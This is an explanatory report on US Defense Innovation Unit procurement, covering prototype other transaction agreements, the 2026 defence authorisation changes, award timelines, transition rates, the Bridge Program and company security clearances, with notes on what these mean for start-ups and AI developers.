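A company's intellectual property claims are part of the score, so they need some care. A company that restricts everything may raise concerns that the Pentagon would become dependent on it, while one that restricts nothing weakens its position before negotiations begin. The starting terms are fairly favourable to companies. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Work With Us* page for commercial firms, they generally keep ownership of what they create during the project, and the Pentagon licenses certain rights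 to use it. The law firm PilieroMazza adds that OTAs fall outside the Bayh-Dole Act, which governs the government's rights in inventions made with federal money.

After the pitch, DIU either invites a full proposal, says it is not interested, or says it likes the idea but has no money for it. A pitch stays valid for 180 days, and DIU can still ask for a proposal if it finds the money in that time. After 180 days, the company can no longer win an award for that area of interest.

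The third answer is possible because DIU mostly spends its partners' money, though it can sometimes cover a funding shortfall. For one Harmonious Rook agreement, DIU provided $2.1 million, almost 65% of the total, when the need was urgent and one partner had no funds immediately available.

### The proposal and the negotiation

The full proposal has a technical part and a price part. The technical part includes a statement of work and a detailed schedule. The price part gives a total price and evidence that it is fair, such as a commercial price list. The company can discuss ideas with officials while it writes the proposal.

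The parties negotiate terms at the same stage, and the company may propose its own, such as the user licence or service agreement that its civilian customers sign. DIU can adopt customary industry terms where the law allows and they meet the government's needs, but it warns that the government cannot accept some terms. *An Offeror's Legal Guide to Commercial Solutions Openings* (Burkhart, McAdams and Beard, 2026) advises companies to consider proposing a licence if they sell software as a service, their technology is largely proprietary or their product is already on sale. Most AI developers meet all three descriptions. A developer would also first propose its use restrictions at this stage.

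Only an agreements officer can commit the government. Neither a general who wants the product nor the DIU project manager in regular contact with the company has that authority. A request for a proposal does not guarantee an agreement either, because the government can cancel it at any time before signing.

The government never pays for a company's brief, and it pays for the pitch or the proposal only if it has specifically said it will. Once the agreement is in force, it pays as the company reaches milestones, so a small firm has good reason to negotiate an early first milestone.

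After signing an agreement, the two sides can extend the trial to new uses if both consent, including uses from other federal agencies. The agreement must also define success. That definition matters to the company because a successful trial allows the Pentagon to order production without another competition.

### Secrecy and foreign owners

Every brief, pitch and proposal must be unclassified, even when the product will handle classified information. The space-threat software, for example, has to take in classified intelligence reports, but bidders had to explain it using only unclassified material. This rule lets companies without security clearances compete, though they may need clearances later to do the work.

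DIU treats submissions as confidential even though they are unclassified, and a company can mark pages that the government may use only for evaluation. By bidding, however, the company allows DIU to show its material to outside advisers, who sign non-disclosure agreements with the government.

Foreign-owned firms may bid alone or with an American partner. Their chances depend partly on whether they can get the clearances and approvals to receive restricted information, and they may not find out until they have spent money on a bid. Up to September 2023, companies based abroad had won 27 of DIU's 450 prototype agreements, worth $75.9 million of the $1.7 billion total, according to DIU's *FY 2023 Annual Report*. Australian firms won seven, worth $48.6 million, British firms seven, worth $13.6 million, and Canadian firms five, worth $3.2 million. These figures go by where a company is based,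 so they leave out American subsidiaries of foreign groups.

### Hybrid Space Architecture

One of DIU's larger competitions was for Hybrid Space Architecture, a project to pass data securely between government and commercial networks. Officials described it to GAO as a resilient internet in space. DIU received 132 proposals and by the end of fiscal 2023 had signed nine agreements worth $26.0 million in total, averaging about $2.9 million each. Roughly one proposal in fifteen succeeded, about twice the general rate for 2024.

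DIU did not measure the proposals against a fixed requirement. Its officials said this let them learn from what the companies offered, since commercial technology was ahead of the Pentagon's own. DIU also had no fixed number of awards. It could pay for only eight at first and added more later as new needs came up. In an ordinary competition for one contract, most of those nine companies would have lost.

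The number of awards also depended on the available funding, and some of the 123 unsuccessful proposals may well have been good. Officials had spent years discussing the options with industry before DIU published the project.

### The law behind the agreement

The legal basis for prototype OTAs is section 4022 of Title 10, the part of the US Code that covers the armed forces. PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects* reproduces the current text. DIU accounted for only $403.8 million of the more than $16 billion that the Pentagon committed through prototype OTAs in fiscal 2024.

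"Prototype" has a broader meaning in this law than in ordinary speech. It covers a proof of concept, a model, a process (including a business process), agile software development, reverse engineering to replace obsolete parts, and "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". The last category can include a finished product, such as a language model that banks have used for two years and an army headquarters is trying out for planning. The project must still be directly relevant to making forces or equipment more effective, and DIU limits the quantity to what it needs to prove that the prototype works or is useful.

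The Pentagon may sign a prototype OTA only if at least one of four conditions holds:

- a nontraditional defence contractor or a nonprofit research institution takes part "to a significant extent";
- every significant participant outside the government is a small business or a nontraditional contractor;
- at least a third of the cost comes from sources other than the federal government;
- the agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

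Most companies that bid to DIU don't need to consider this list, because they meet its first condition as nontraditional vendors. These include start-ups bidding alone and large civilian firms like Microsoft. Beck told Congress that over 91% of DIU's awards had gone to nontraditional vendors.

The list matters more to a traditional contractor, which must find $2 million from non-federal sources if it bids alone for a $6 million project. Its past research spending doesn't count towards this, and costs it incurs during negotiations count only if an official approves them in writing. If it brings in a nontraditional partner with a significant role, it doesn't have to contribute.

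That makes a start-up valuable as a partner, but the first condition can be interpreted loosely because the statute does not define "significant". GAO found that the Pentagon has no overall data on how much work nontraditional firms do under these agreements. The conditions don't keep large contractors out. From fiscal 2021 to 2024, Lockheed Martin received $3.1 billion and Northrop Grumman $2.7 billion through OTAs, not counting any money they received through consortia, the industry groups that pass on about half of the prototype funding.

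An agreement worth more than $5 million must normally let the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, examine the records of everyone taking part. DIU's average award is about that size, so many winners will face this clause. The statute allows exceptions, although DIU's solicitation describes the clause as mandatory. The clause does not apply to a firm that has made no other agreement giving the government audit access in the past year. If a firm's only recent government agreements were OTAs or similar, GAO may see only the kinds of record that those agreements already made available. The Pentagon can also waive the clause in the public interest if it tells Congress first. The right to examine records ends three years after the final payment. A first-time supplier has reason to raise the exceptions during negotiation.

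For prototype projects worth between $100 million and $500 million, DIU's director must find in writing that using an OTA is essential to the project's success. Above $500 million, the director must find that it is essential to critical national security objectives and give Congress's defence committees 30 days' notice.

### What the 2026 defence authorisation act changed

Two procedures share the name "commercial solutions opening". DIU's is based on section 4022 and leads to an OTA, while the other is based on section 3458 and leads to a contract under the standard procurement rules. Some offices combine them, as the Army did in February 2026 for a counter-drone competition that stays open until the end of 2028.

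The act of December 2025 rewrote much of section 3458. The amendments listed in PolicyRisk's *Authority to Acquire Innovative Commercial Products and Commercial Services* include these:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| What the Pentagon may buy | "Innovative" commercial products and services | Any commercial product or service, and other items that need no development |
| Who reviews proposals | Peers | Peers, technical experts or operational reviewers |
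| Contracts above $100 million | A senior official must first find in writing that the effort meets mission needs | No such finding; the Pentagon still notifies Congress within 45 days of the award |
| Follow-on production | No mention | Allowed, including without a further competition |
| Price | Fixed | Fixed |

The act changes little directly for a company bidding to DIU. Its only amendment to section 4022 corrected the spelling of an official's title. The indirect effect could be larger, because every military service can now use a DIU-style competition for everyday commercial purchases. Defense Secretary Hegseth has told the services to prefer such methods, and in March 2025 he made CSOs and OTAs the default for software.

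Specialists disagree about what the new production clause allows. Burkhart and colleagues, of the law firm Holland & Knight, conclude that the Pentagon can now skip the prototype and sign a production OTA directly from a CSO. Kwastel and Murphy (2026), in *Expanding Other Transaction Authority to Support the Pivot*, written for the research organisation MITRE, think the law still requires research or a prototype, and they ask Congress to pass a new statute removing that requirement.

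The wording seems to support Kwastel and Murphy. The amended section permits a follow-on production transaction "as defined in section 4022", and that definition covers work that continues "a successfully completed prototype project". The Army nevertheless lists production OTAs among the awards it may make in its counter-drone competition. A company that accepts one without a prototype runs some risk that a losing rival will challenge the award.

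Kwastel and Murphy point to another weakness, which particularly affects software companies. The Pentagon's regulations still confine prototype OTAs to weapons and weapon systems, although the statute is broader. In *Telesto Group v. United States*, a recent case about an Army business system, the Court of Federal Claims remarked in a footnote that the losing bidder might have succeeded if it had challenged on this ground. Future losing bidders presumably will. Kwastel and Murphy want the Pentagon to withdraw the regulations.

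### Sixty to ninety days

DIU aims to sign an agreement within 60 to 90 days of receiving a company's proposal. Its *Work With Us* page still advertises the Commercial Solutions Opening (CSO) as "often awarding within 60-90 days".

GAO compared the target with DIU's agreements from fiscal 2016 to 2023 and found that 85% took longer than 90 days. It reports an average of about 172 days, though this may cover only the late awards, in which case the overall average would be somewhat lower. GAO counted from the day DIU received a proposal. "Proposal" probably means the initial brief, since GAO uses the same word for the 132 submissions to Hybrid Space Architecture. If it means the full proposal, companies waited even longer than these figures suggest.

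DIU was not getting faster, either. An award took 197 days on average in fiscal 2023, according to GovConWire's *Defense Innovation Unit Transitioned 10 Commercial Prototypes to DOD Users*. Even the successes Beck picked out for Congress took longer than 90 days. A set of agreements for software to coordinate drones took five months, though Beck was counting from the original concept. A competition for small uncrewed boats opened in January 2024 and produced three awards "by summer".

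Suppose a start-up spends $400,000 a month and has $4 million in the bank, enough for ten months. If it plans on a 90-day wait and the award takes 172 days, the extra 82 days cost it about $1.1 million.

| Time to award | Spending while it waits | Months of cash left at signing |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | $1.2 million | 7.0 |
| 172 days | $2.3 million | 4.3 |
| 197 days | $2.6 million | 3.5 |

The delay hurts the firm's next round of funding. With a Pentagon agreement and seven months of cash, the firm can negotiate with investors, but with only three and a half months of cash it has to take more or less what they offer. It would have paid its engineers anyway, and that money isn't wasted if they are also working for civilian customers. The delay would hardly affect a large AI developer.

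A wait of 172 days is still respectable for a government, since it is within the three to nine months that most AFWERX awards take and DIU's agreements are usually bigger. But companies plan around the target DIU advertises. DIU officials told GAO that they had looked into why they missed it in 2023 and had considered changing it. They kept it as an ideal that they did not expect to reach soon. GAO criticised DIU for not using what it had learned to make the goal more achievable. In August 2026 GAO still listed all six of its recommendations to DIU as open, including those on setting measurable targets and using the results. DIU has said that it will include targets in its fiscal 2026 assessment.

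### How bids fail

DIU's rules give a bid many places to fail, and some failures are hard to recognise from outside.

| What goes wrong | How it shows | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| The brief arrives late, or by some route other than the website | DIU does not read it | Prepare most of the text before the problem appears |
| The product does not really answer the problem | No invitation to pitch | Ask DIU about the need first, and skip poor matches |
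| The brief is good but DIU has no more places for pitches | Looks the same as a poor match | Bid again on a later problem |
| DIU doubts that the company will survive | Questions at the pitch about funding and customers | Bring evidence of revenue or investors |
| The company claims too much intellectual property | Objections to the data rights at the pitch, or slow negotiations | Restrict only what the business depends on |
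| The partner has no money | Expressions of interest but no request for a proposal | Ask early which office will pay, and from which year's budget |
| A traditional contractor bids alone | DIU asks for a third of the cost | Give a nontraditional partner a real share of the work |
| A foreign owner blocks access to restricted information | Good technical reviews but no agreement | Find an American partner before bidding |
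| The company insists on terms the government cannot accept | Talks stall after everything else is settled | Show DIU the licence terms at the pitch |
| The company is not in the federal supplier register | Everyone is ready to sign but cannot | Register before bidding, not after |

DIU promises to reply within 30 days if it wants a pitch. If it doesn't, it promises only to try to let the company know as soon as it can, so a company that has heard nothing after 30 days has usually been turned down.

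A failed bid probably costs a start-up the most when time runs out because the partner has no money. For months the bid seems to be succeeding, since the officials are friendly and nobody has said no. Over the full 180 days, the start-up in the example would spend about $2.4 million.

The CSO is also no longer the only way to get a DIU agreement. DIU can sign prototype OTAs with firms that do well in some of its prize challenges, without another competition. It plans to do this for low-cost surveillance aircraft, according to ExecutiveGov's *DIU Seeks Low-Cost Unmanned ISR Systems via $100M Challenge*. A company with a working aircraft may prefer that route because it can demonstrate the aircraft in two rounds of test flights instead of describing it in a five-page brief.

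## Moving from prototype to production

By September 2024, DIU had signed 531 prototype agreements, of which about 75 had led to a production contract. Some of the rest were still running, some had failed, and others had produced something that worked but that nobody had bought.

### How a trial becomes an order

A company can receive a follow-on production award without a second competition only if its prototype met the criteria in its agreement. Officials on two programmes that planned to use this route told GAO that they cared more about the time it could save than about the type of contract that followed.

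DIU records a success in a "success memo", after which the buyer can start negotiating. DIU began seeking small uncrewed boats in January 2024. It had issued the success memos by the end of that year, according to Beck, and the Navy then began talks on production.

A company whose prototype succeeds can still lose the production award to a competitor. According to DIU's slides for MHSRS, a military medical research conference, one to five companies typically build prototypes, and one or two get the production award.

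The order can be a production OTA, whose terms the two sides negotiate, or a standard contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Officials tend to choose standard contracts for expensive weapons, mainly because the standard clauses make contractors show their costs. One official who had signed a production OTA told GAO that the government would have got a better deal under a standard contract. Some Army officials wanted to use production OTAs, but their leaders thought the programmes were too expensive for them. One part of the Pentagon has turned down requests for production OTAs because it lacked officials with enough experience to write them.

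The choice also affects whether a company can leave on its own. Under a standard contract the government can end the deal unilaterally, but the contractor generally can't. Some OTAs let the contractor withdraw without the government's consent. An AI developer that worries about how a customer will use its model in three years has a good reason to ask for an OTA with that term.

A start-up may struggle to move to a standard contract. In two Army programmes that GAO examined, nontraditional firms had difficulty with the cost rules. On one programme, the main contractor solved this by buying the firm. On the other, the main contractor helped its smaller partners comply, which added two to three months. Congress has since exempted nontraditional contractors from the Cost Accounting Standards, so these difficulties should be less common.

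### Who pays for the trial, and who buys

Military partners supplied more than 90% of the $1.7 billion in DIU's prototype agreements up to 2023, so DIU's own share was under $170 million over eight years. The Air Force paid all $52.2 million for the Blended Wing Body, a design for a more fuel-efficient aircraft.

Partner funding has an advantage, since a partner that pays for a trial presumably wants the product, but it limited DIU to projects that some partner would fund. War on the Rocks' *To Implement Acquisition Transformation, Empower Military Mavericks* (2026) attributes some of the unit's best projects to "coincidental alignment" between funded problems and companies that had a solution.

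A partner that has paid for a trial has not promised to buy anything. To buy, it needs a budget, which it may have to request two years ahead. DIU took on one project, a set of software tools that help troops find targets using public data, because the partner had already put money for the purchase into its future budgets. Even so, the prototype was complete in 2023 and DIU did not report a production agreement until November 2024.

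A regional command can run a trial, but the product also needs an owner, normally one of the military services, to train troops, stock spare parts and pay for repairs for years afterwards. DIU now requires every project to have a "pathway to scale", meaning a partnership with a service or another body that can buy in quantity, such as Special Operations Command. The older projects often had something similar on paper. In five of the six that GAO studied closely, documents written before the award named a possible route to production.

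Unfinished testing is another obstacle. A prototype that works in a trial may still lack permission to run on military networks, or may never have been tested at a proper range. One Army missile-defence programme did not use the follow-on shortcut because it still had to develop and test its technology and plan for maintenance. Officials told GAO that the shortcut suits a software application better than a large piece of hardware, which may also need a new factory and new suppliers.

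Sometimes the right decision is not to buy. The Army used an OTA to develop a longer-range version of its Paladin howitzer, then found that the new turret and gun tube could not withstand repeated firing. It stopped work in December 2022 and cancelled the programme the following year. It was much better to find the problem in a trial than in production, although anyone counting transitions would record the project as a failure.

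### An undersea vehicle, a data service and a headset

It can take years for a successful prototype to lead to a production contract. The Pentagon spent $16.9 million on two prototypes of a small underwater vehicle that the Navy wanted for finding and identifying objects on the sea floor. Both succeeded in 2019, but the only production contract came in 2023.

Four years is a long time for a small company to wait. If one of the firms had kept a team of 15 ready to start production when the Navy called, at $200,000 a person per year, it would have spent $12 million over that time, more than its likely share of the prototype money. A firm with other customers could afford this, but a start-up that relied on the Navy would probably have lost the team or closed.

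Cyber Threat Telemetry went much better. The project began in 2021 and bought commercial data on malicious online activity to help US Cyber Command see what attackers were doing. It cost $3.4 million across four agreements. All four finished by early 2023, and three led to production awards from Cyber Command by September 2024. Cyber Command was the user, and from the start it was ready to pay for both the trial and the purchase. The companies sold data, so they didn't need to build factories. Of the products in GAO's examples, this data is probably the closest to what an AI developer sells.

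A production award can be worth far less than its ceiling, as the Army's augmented-reality headset shows. Microsoft adapted its commercial headset so that soldiers could see maps, sensor data and targets, and the Army gave the company a ten-year production OTA with a ceiling of $21.9 billion. Hardware and software problems delayed the programme, and the Army later cut it and reduced the value of the award. By April 2025 the Army had committed about $1.4 billion, or 6% of the original ceiling. It was then planning to return to prototyping, with a new competition to design a different version.

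The headset made the transition from prototype to production, on paper at enormous scale. A list of successful transitions would include it, though it had not become the standard equipment that the contract ceiling implied.

### How to read a success rate

DIU reported that 51% of its work had reached production by the end of fiscal 2023. By a different measure, which is also correct, the rate was about 14%, since 62 of the 450 agreements it had signed over the same period had led to production.

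GAO explains in the body of its audit that the 51% is a share of the projects with at least one completed prototype agreement, though in the summary it describes the figure as a share of completed prototypes. A project can contain several agreements. Cyber Threat Telemetry counts as one success out of one by project, but three out of four by agreement. The undersea vehicle also counts as one out of one by project, though one of its two firms is still waiting. DIU's method leaves out any project in which no company has finished yet.

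The share that reaches production can differ widely depending on whether projects or agreements are counted. Of the six projects that GAO studied, three (50%) had led to a production award by November 2024. Those projects contained 22 agreements, of which five (23%) had led to production. GAO did not pick the six at random, so they are weak evidence about DIU as a whole.

But the 14% figure is too low because it includes agreements that had barely begun. Prototypes take one to two years. DIU signed 90 agreements in fiscal 2023, 11% more than the year before, according to the trade publication Defense Daily. About 171 of the 450 agreements were therefore less than two years old. Leaving those out gives 62 out of 279, or 22%.

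| What the 62 production awards are divided by | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All agreements signed, fiscal 2016 to 2023 | 450 | 14% |
| Agreements signed before fiscal 2022 | 279 | 22% |
| Projects with a completed prototype (DIU's method, which counts successful projects instead of the 62) | at most about 122 | 51% |

The middle row is the most useful for a company, though it is approximate because a few of the 62 may have come from newer agreements. Another check is to compare each year's transitions with the agreements DIU signed two years earlier.

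| Fiscal year | Transitions | Agreements signed two years earlier | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 55 | 31% |
| 2023 | 10 | 72 | 14% |
| 2024 | 13 | 81 | 16% |

Over the three years there were 40 production contracts and 208 prototype agreements, a ratio of 19%. (Inside Defense reported the 72 and the growth rate used to calculate the 55.) So a company with a DIU prototype agreement has had roughly a one in five chance of a production contract. About one proposal in 30 wins an agreement, so about one in 150 ends in production.

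A rate of one in five isn't necessarily bad, because DIU often pays several rivals to try different approaches and then keeps the best, which lowers the share of agreements that reach production. DIU officials told GAO that having about half of projects reach production reflected a reasonable level of risk. If every project did, DIU would probably be choosing only safe ones. But DIU had no consistent standard for judging itself, because it set a target transition rate in some years and not in others.

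The latest transition rate that DIU has given Congress is 56%, up from 51%. Beck reported it in his May 2025 testimony, and it covers the years up to fiscal 2024. Counted by agreement, the rate barely changed. Adding 2024's 13 transitions to the earlier 62 makes 75 out of 531, still about 14%. Beck's successor, Owen West, gave no transition rate in his testimony a year later.

### What counts as a transition

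The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) defines a transition fairly generously, as a successfully completed prototype that leads to a production or service contract with any part of the US government. Its *FY 2022 DIU Transitions Impact Memo* also includes listings on the GSA schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated prices from which federal agencies can buy. A listing makes buying easier but does not oblige any agency to buy.

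DIU valued its first 62 transitions at more than $5.5 billion, but that figure adds up the contract ceilings, the most the Pentagon could spend under each contract. Vannevar Labs, a Californian company whose software analyses what adversaries publish online, won a production OTA worth up to $99 million. The first order was for $16 million, according to Defense Daily's *DIU Awards Vannevar Labs Contract To Transition Data Analysis Solution Into Production*. Journalists and investors who hear about a large production award should ask how much the customer has committed so far.

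None of these measures shows whether troops use the product. West told Congress that commercial technology in the hands of troops was "the only measure of transition that matters". This is a much stricter test than the one behind the 56%, and DIU has not given Congress a transition rate based on it.

### The Pentagon's missing records

DIU accounts for a small part of the Pentagon's OTA spending. In fiscal 2024 the whole department committed over $16 billion through prototype OTAs and $2 billion through production OTAs. The ratio between these figures does not show how much prototype spending leads to production or use, because production follows prototypes by years, many prototypes go on to standard contracts that the $2 billion leaves out, and a "prototype" sometimes goes straight into service.

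GAO looked at 18 weapon and space programmes that had used prototype OTAs and asked how each planned to get equipment to the forces.

| Route from the prototype OTA | Programmes |
|---|---|
| Standard contracts for more development, then for production | 10 |
| Follow-on award without a new competition | 2 |
| No production stage; the prototypes themselves enter service | 2 |
| Undecided, or cancelled | 4 |

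The two programmes without a production stage belong to the Space Development Agency. Its satellites last about five years, and it replaces them with newer batches, each under a new prototype OTA. Judged by production contracts, both programmes would count as failures, even though they planned to have more than 100 satellites in orbit by 2026.

The Pentagon can't say how many prototypes lead to standard production contracts, because its contract database does not link the two. It asks officials to report the links by hand once a year. For fiscal 2023 they listed 48 standard production contracts that had followed from prototypes, but GAO found that only seven fit that description. Most of the others were other transaction agreements, some of them for prototypes. The Pentagon had accidentally left a field out of the reporting form and has since restored it.

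Congress has been encouraging a method of buying, and the President has ordered the Pentagon to prefer it, although no one knows how often it leads to equipment for troops. GAO recommended that the Pentagon track these contracts systematically and collect better data on which members of industry consortia do the work. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations, but in early 2026 GAO still listed them as open, along with the six it had made to DIU.

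### Evidence from the Air Force's open topics

Counting transitions can't show whether a programme caused them, because a firm that wins an award and later sells to the Pentagon might have done so anyway. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) overcame this problem in *Opening up Military Innovation*, a study of the Air Force's small-business research awards that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2025.

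From 2018 the Air Force ran its open topics alongside conventional ones, which asked for something specific, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In both, three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the Air Force ranked the proposals by score and funded those above a cutoff. Firms just above the cutoff are much like firms just below it, so comparing the two groups gives a good estimate of the award's effect. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

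The main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award before. The researchers followed them to early 2023.

| Outcome | Effect of winning an open award | Average in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Later Pentagon contract outside the small-business programme | +11.4 percentage points | about 17% |
| Later venture capital investment | +12 points | about 7% |
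| A patent | +8.9 points | about 11% |

Winning a conventional award had no positive effect on any of these. It did make a firm more likely to win another small-business award, which is how some companies come to rely on research grants without selling a product. The researchers also found no effect from conventional awards made before 2018, so the result isn't due to conventional projects needing more time or open ones crowding them out.

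Leaving a topic open seems to make a difference in itself, beyond attracting different firms. Firms that applied to open topics were younger, less likely to have sold to the Pentagon, and more often based in places like Silicon Valley. But Howell and colleagues found that the effect did not depend on the younger or smaller firms, and that it held for firms that had applied to conventional topics before. They also used a machine-learning model to measure how specific each conventional topic was, and found that the vaguer ones led to more patenting. They suggest that firms bring the Air Force useful things it had not heard of, and that an award lets a firm show investors that a large customer is interested.

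The study has some limits. The evidence is strongest for firms near the cutoff, though the results were similar across the whole sample. One of the four researchers worked for the Air Force. The first outcome it measures is a contract of any size, which doesn't show whether the technology reached troops in quantity. A few firms did go on to win large contracts. Anduril, the weapons company, got its first government contract from an open topic in 2019 and by 2023 had won at least $756 million in contracts from the Navy, the Air Force and Special Operations Command.

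This is still the best evidence that any of these schemes leads to military purchases. It also suggests that AFWERX may lose some of the benefit of vague topics by moving to "focused" ones. The study of DIU's catalogue by Kapstein and colleagues found an effect of about the same size, but with a less reliable method.

### Demonstrations instead of purchases

Critics say the hubs demonstrate technology well but struggle to get it bought. Much of this criticism comes from insiders. When DIU changed its strategy in 2023, it said its earlier work had had limited effect, partly because the Pentagon struggles to buy new technology in quantity. West said the Pentagon's leaders "don't really care about 'performance art'" and want to know what DIU has done for frontline forces, according to DefenseScoop's *DIU aims to reduce the military’s ‘cost per kill’* (2026). He also told staff that they had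 attended 40 conferences since the start of the year, with mixed results for the mission.

War on the Rocks argues instead that DIU's methods work but the rest of the Pentagon never learned them, because DIU worked with small groups of officers and sent them back to services that did not value the experience. It proposes that DIU train buyers as the Navy's Top Gun school trains pilots, then return them to their services to teach others. If this is right, more demonstrations won't help much, because too few people know how to turn one into a contract.

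DIU's defenders reply that its job until 2023 was to prove that the method could work, and that it did. A GAO official made the same point to Federal News Network, saying that a good number of the 450 awards had made it into production and that buying at scale was the next step. This is fair, though it may not satisfy start-ups that ran out of money after a successful trial.

The other reply is a list of recent purchases, and the best example is the uncrewed boat. Saronic Technologies was one of the firms in DIU's 2024 boat competition. Federal News Network's *DIU leans into risk to field commercial tech faster* (2026) reports that the company turned its 24-foot Corsair from an idea into an actual boat in four months. Saronic later received a $392 million contract. On 8 June 2026 one of its boats rescued two American helicopter pilots near the Strait of Hormuz, the first rescue of its kind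 in combat. Four more firms from the same competition have contracts and are working with military commands. Another 2024 DIU competition, for cheap cruise missiles, led to what is now an Air Force programme with its own budget line.

These cases are impressive and different in kind from a catalogue listing, but they are a handful of projects, chosen by DIU and its supporters, that had strong wartime demand. The Navy was involved in the boats early, and DIU added its own money, which most of its earlier projects did not get. The critics seem to have been largely right about the years up to 2023. It is too early to judge the period since, because DIU's budget only grew in fiscal 2024 and projects that began then are only now finishing.

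Other hubs are harder to judge. NATO's DIANA does not separate adoptions from tests in its published total, so readers can't tell from it whether the critics are right. Ukraine's Brave1 marketplace partly avoids the problem of moving products from prototype to production, because nobody has to hand a product over to another buyer after the trial.

West promised that DIU would publish scorecards online and share them with Congress. They would cover equipment in the field and cost reductions as well as speed of contracting. In July 2026 he said more would come out later that summer. ExecutiveGov's *Travis Metz Named DIU Acting Director* reports that West has since left to run the Pentagon's drone programmes and that his deputy, Travis Metz, is acting director. If Metz keeps the scorecards, they will help show whether the charge still holds.

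### The Bridge Program

In August 2026 DIU set up a new unit, the Bridge Program, to deal with what holds up working prototypes. "Delivering prototypes quickly is no longer good enough," West wrote in the memo that launched it, which MeriTalk's *DIU Launches Bridge Program to Speed Commercial Tech Adoption* quotes. Sarah Pearson runs it. Apart from helping companies get security clearances, it works on three things:

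- shared buildings where companies can do classified work, so that each start-up need not build its own;
- faster cybersecurity approval, which a product needs before it can run on military networks;
- testing for young companies that have nowhere to demonstrate their products.

West gave DIU a year to open shared classified sites around the country, halve the time that cybersecurity approval takes, and offer testing from start to finish. The sites are furthest along, with contracts for nine commercially owned ones in cities including Austin, Boston and Chicago, and another planned for Pittsburgh. Pearson wants to begin cybersecurity approval while a prototype is still in development, rather than afterwards, as has often been the case. That could help software companies a great deal, since a service can't use a finished product without approval, even after a successful trial.

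For now, only companies that already work with DIU can use these services, according to Holland & Knight's *The Pentagon's New Program To Help Companies Obtain A Facility Security Clearance* (2026), though DIU hopes to extend them across the Pentagon. An AI developer that negotiates directly with a military service would not benefit yet.

West's memo mentions budgeting among the causes of delay, but the Bridge Program does nothing directly about it. The programme would not have helped much with the undersea vehicle if, as seems likely, the Navy's money took four years to arrive.

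Since fiscal 2024 Congress has given DIU its own money to get products into use, starting with $589 million. Beck gives the example of small drones that the Army wanted for its infantry companies. DIU put in $15 million in 2024, and the Army had its first drones six months after the idea. DIU's money covered the gap while the Army requested its own funding for later years.

APFIT, a separate Pentagon fund, pays for first purchases of products that have finished development at small or nontraditional firms, usually with $10 million to $50 million at a time. A Pentagon organisation must endorse the project, and the Department of War's *What is APFIT* rules out anything at technology readiness level 6 or below. The fund has grown past $2 billion and has put more than 100 technologies into use, according to GPS World.

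The Drone Dominance Program, which DIU helps to run, goes further by combining the trial with the purchase. It has $1.1 billion to spend over 18 months on cheap attack drones. Companies compete in four rounds, called Gauntlets, and military operators judge them. The Pentagon buys drones in every round, in growing numbers and at falling prices, so a company that does well in one round has an order to fill while it prepares for the next. This approach suits drones because they are cheap and troops use them up quickly, but it would be hard to use for an aircraft.

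A first purchase does not guarantee more, because the special funds run out and the service then has to pay from its regular budget. ExecutiveGov's *Getting Your Technology Past the Valley of Death FAQ* explains that analysts now count this as a second valley of death, between production and a "program of record", the Pentagon's term for a programme with lasting funds of its own. The cheap cruise missiles have made this transition. A company with a first production order should ask whether the service has requested money for the year after the order ends, while there is still time to get into the next budget.

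## Getting security clearance and permission to run on military networks

Bids to DIU are unclassified, but working with classified information requires three approvals. The company needs a facility clearance, which is official permission for it to access classified information. Every employee who will see such information needs a personnel clearance. The software needs an authorisation to operate, which lets it run on a particular military system. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) clears companies and their staff, while the part of the military responsible for the system decides whether to authorise the software.

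In principle, the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) clears a company before its employees, but it will not clear the company until the key managers have their own clearances. Other employees normally get theirs afterwards. The company can seek approval for its software at the same time, but without cleared staff it cannot install or repair anything inside a secret network.

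### Clearing the company

A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, Jones's guide for employers, quotes the federal rule and explains that a government buying office or an already cleared contractor must request the clearance. This sponsor must show a genuine need for access to classified information. A contract that only requires background checks or entry to a military base does not meet this requirement.

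Once DCSA accepts the sponsorship, the company has 20 calendar days to upload its governance documents, an ownership chart and a form on its foreign ties. By calendar day 45, it must submit investigation requests and fingerprints for its key managers. DCSA has to review the documents before the managers can file, so errors in them leave less time to meet the second deadline.

DCSA handles about 1,500 to 1,700 clearance packages a year and returns 67% of them as incomplete, according to a December 2025 newsletter that Jones cites. Companies often send a chart of their staff when DCSA wants a chart of the companies and people that own them, up to the ultimate parent. Others answer the questions on foreign contracts vaguely, or list managers who don't match their governance documents. If a company resubmits with the same defects, DCSA drops the package, but the sponsorship stays in place.

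The senior manager, the facility security officer and the official who watches for insider threats must all hold clearances, though one person may fill more than one of these posts. DCSA also looks at anyone else who can influence the company's management, which may include an investor with a veto on the board. It then decides whether that person needs a clearance or the company may formally exclude them from classified matters.

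The government charges nothing for a facility clearance, which has no expiry date. A company needs a separate approval to keep classified material on its premises. The Pentagon's planned Secure Space Network of about 50 mobile secure rooms could spare some companies the cost of building their own, but they would still need a facility clearance to do classified work there (Holland & Knight, 2026).

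### Foreign owners

DCSA must also be satisfied that no foreign interest can steer the company or gain access to its secrets. The company declares its foreign shareholders, directors, debts, contracts and income on a standard form. A new version, in use since 12 May 2025, lowered the threshold for reporting foreign revenue from 30% to 15% of the company's total, according to Holland & Knight's podcast series *Are We All Clear?*. Answering yes to a question on the form leads to further questions but does not disqualify the company.

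A foreign stake is often curable. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* describes the usual remedies, which get heavier as the foreign owner's power grows.

| Foreign owner's position | Remedy | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Too few votes to elect a director (DCSA's example is 10%) | Board resolution | The board formally records the stake and shuts the owner out of classified information |
| Entitled to a board seat but not in control (example: 25%) | Security control agreement | Cleared American directors and a security committee oversee classified work; no limit on access |
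| In control | Special security agreement | The owner keeps a voice in the business; top secret and some other information may need a government finding that release won't harm the national interest |
| In control | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Three cleared American citizens vote the shares; no limit on access |

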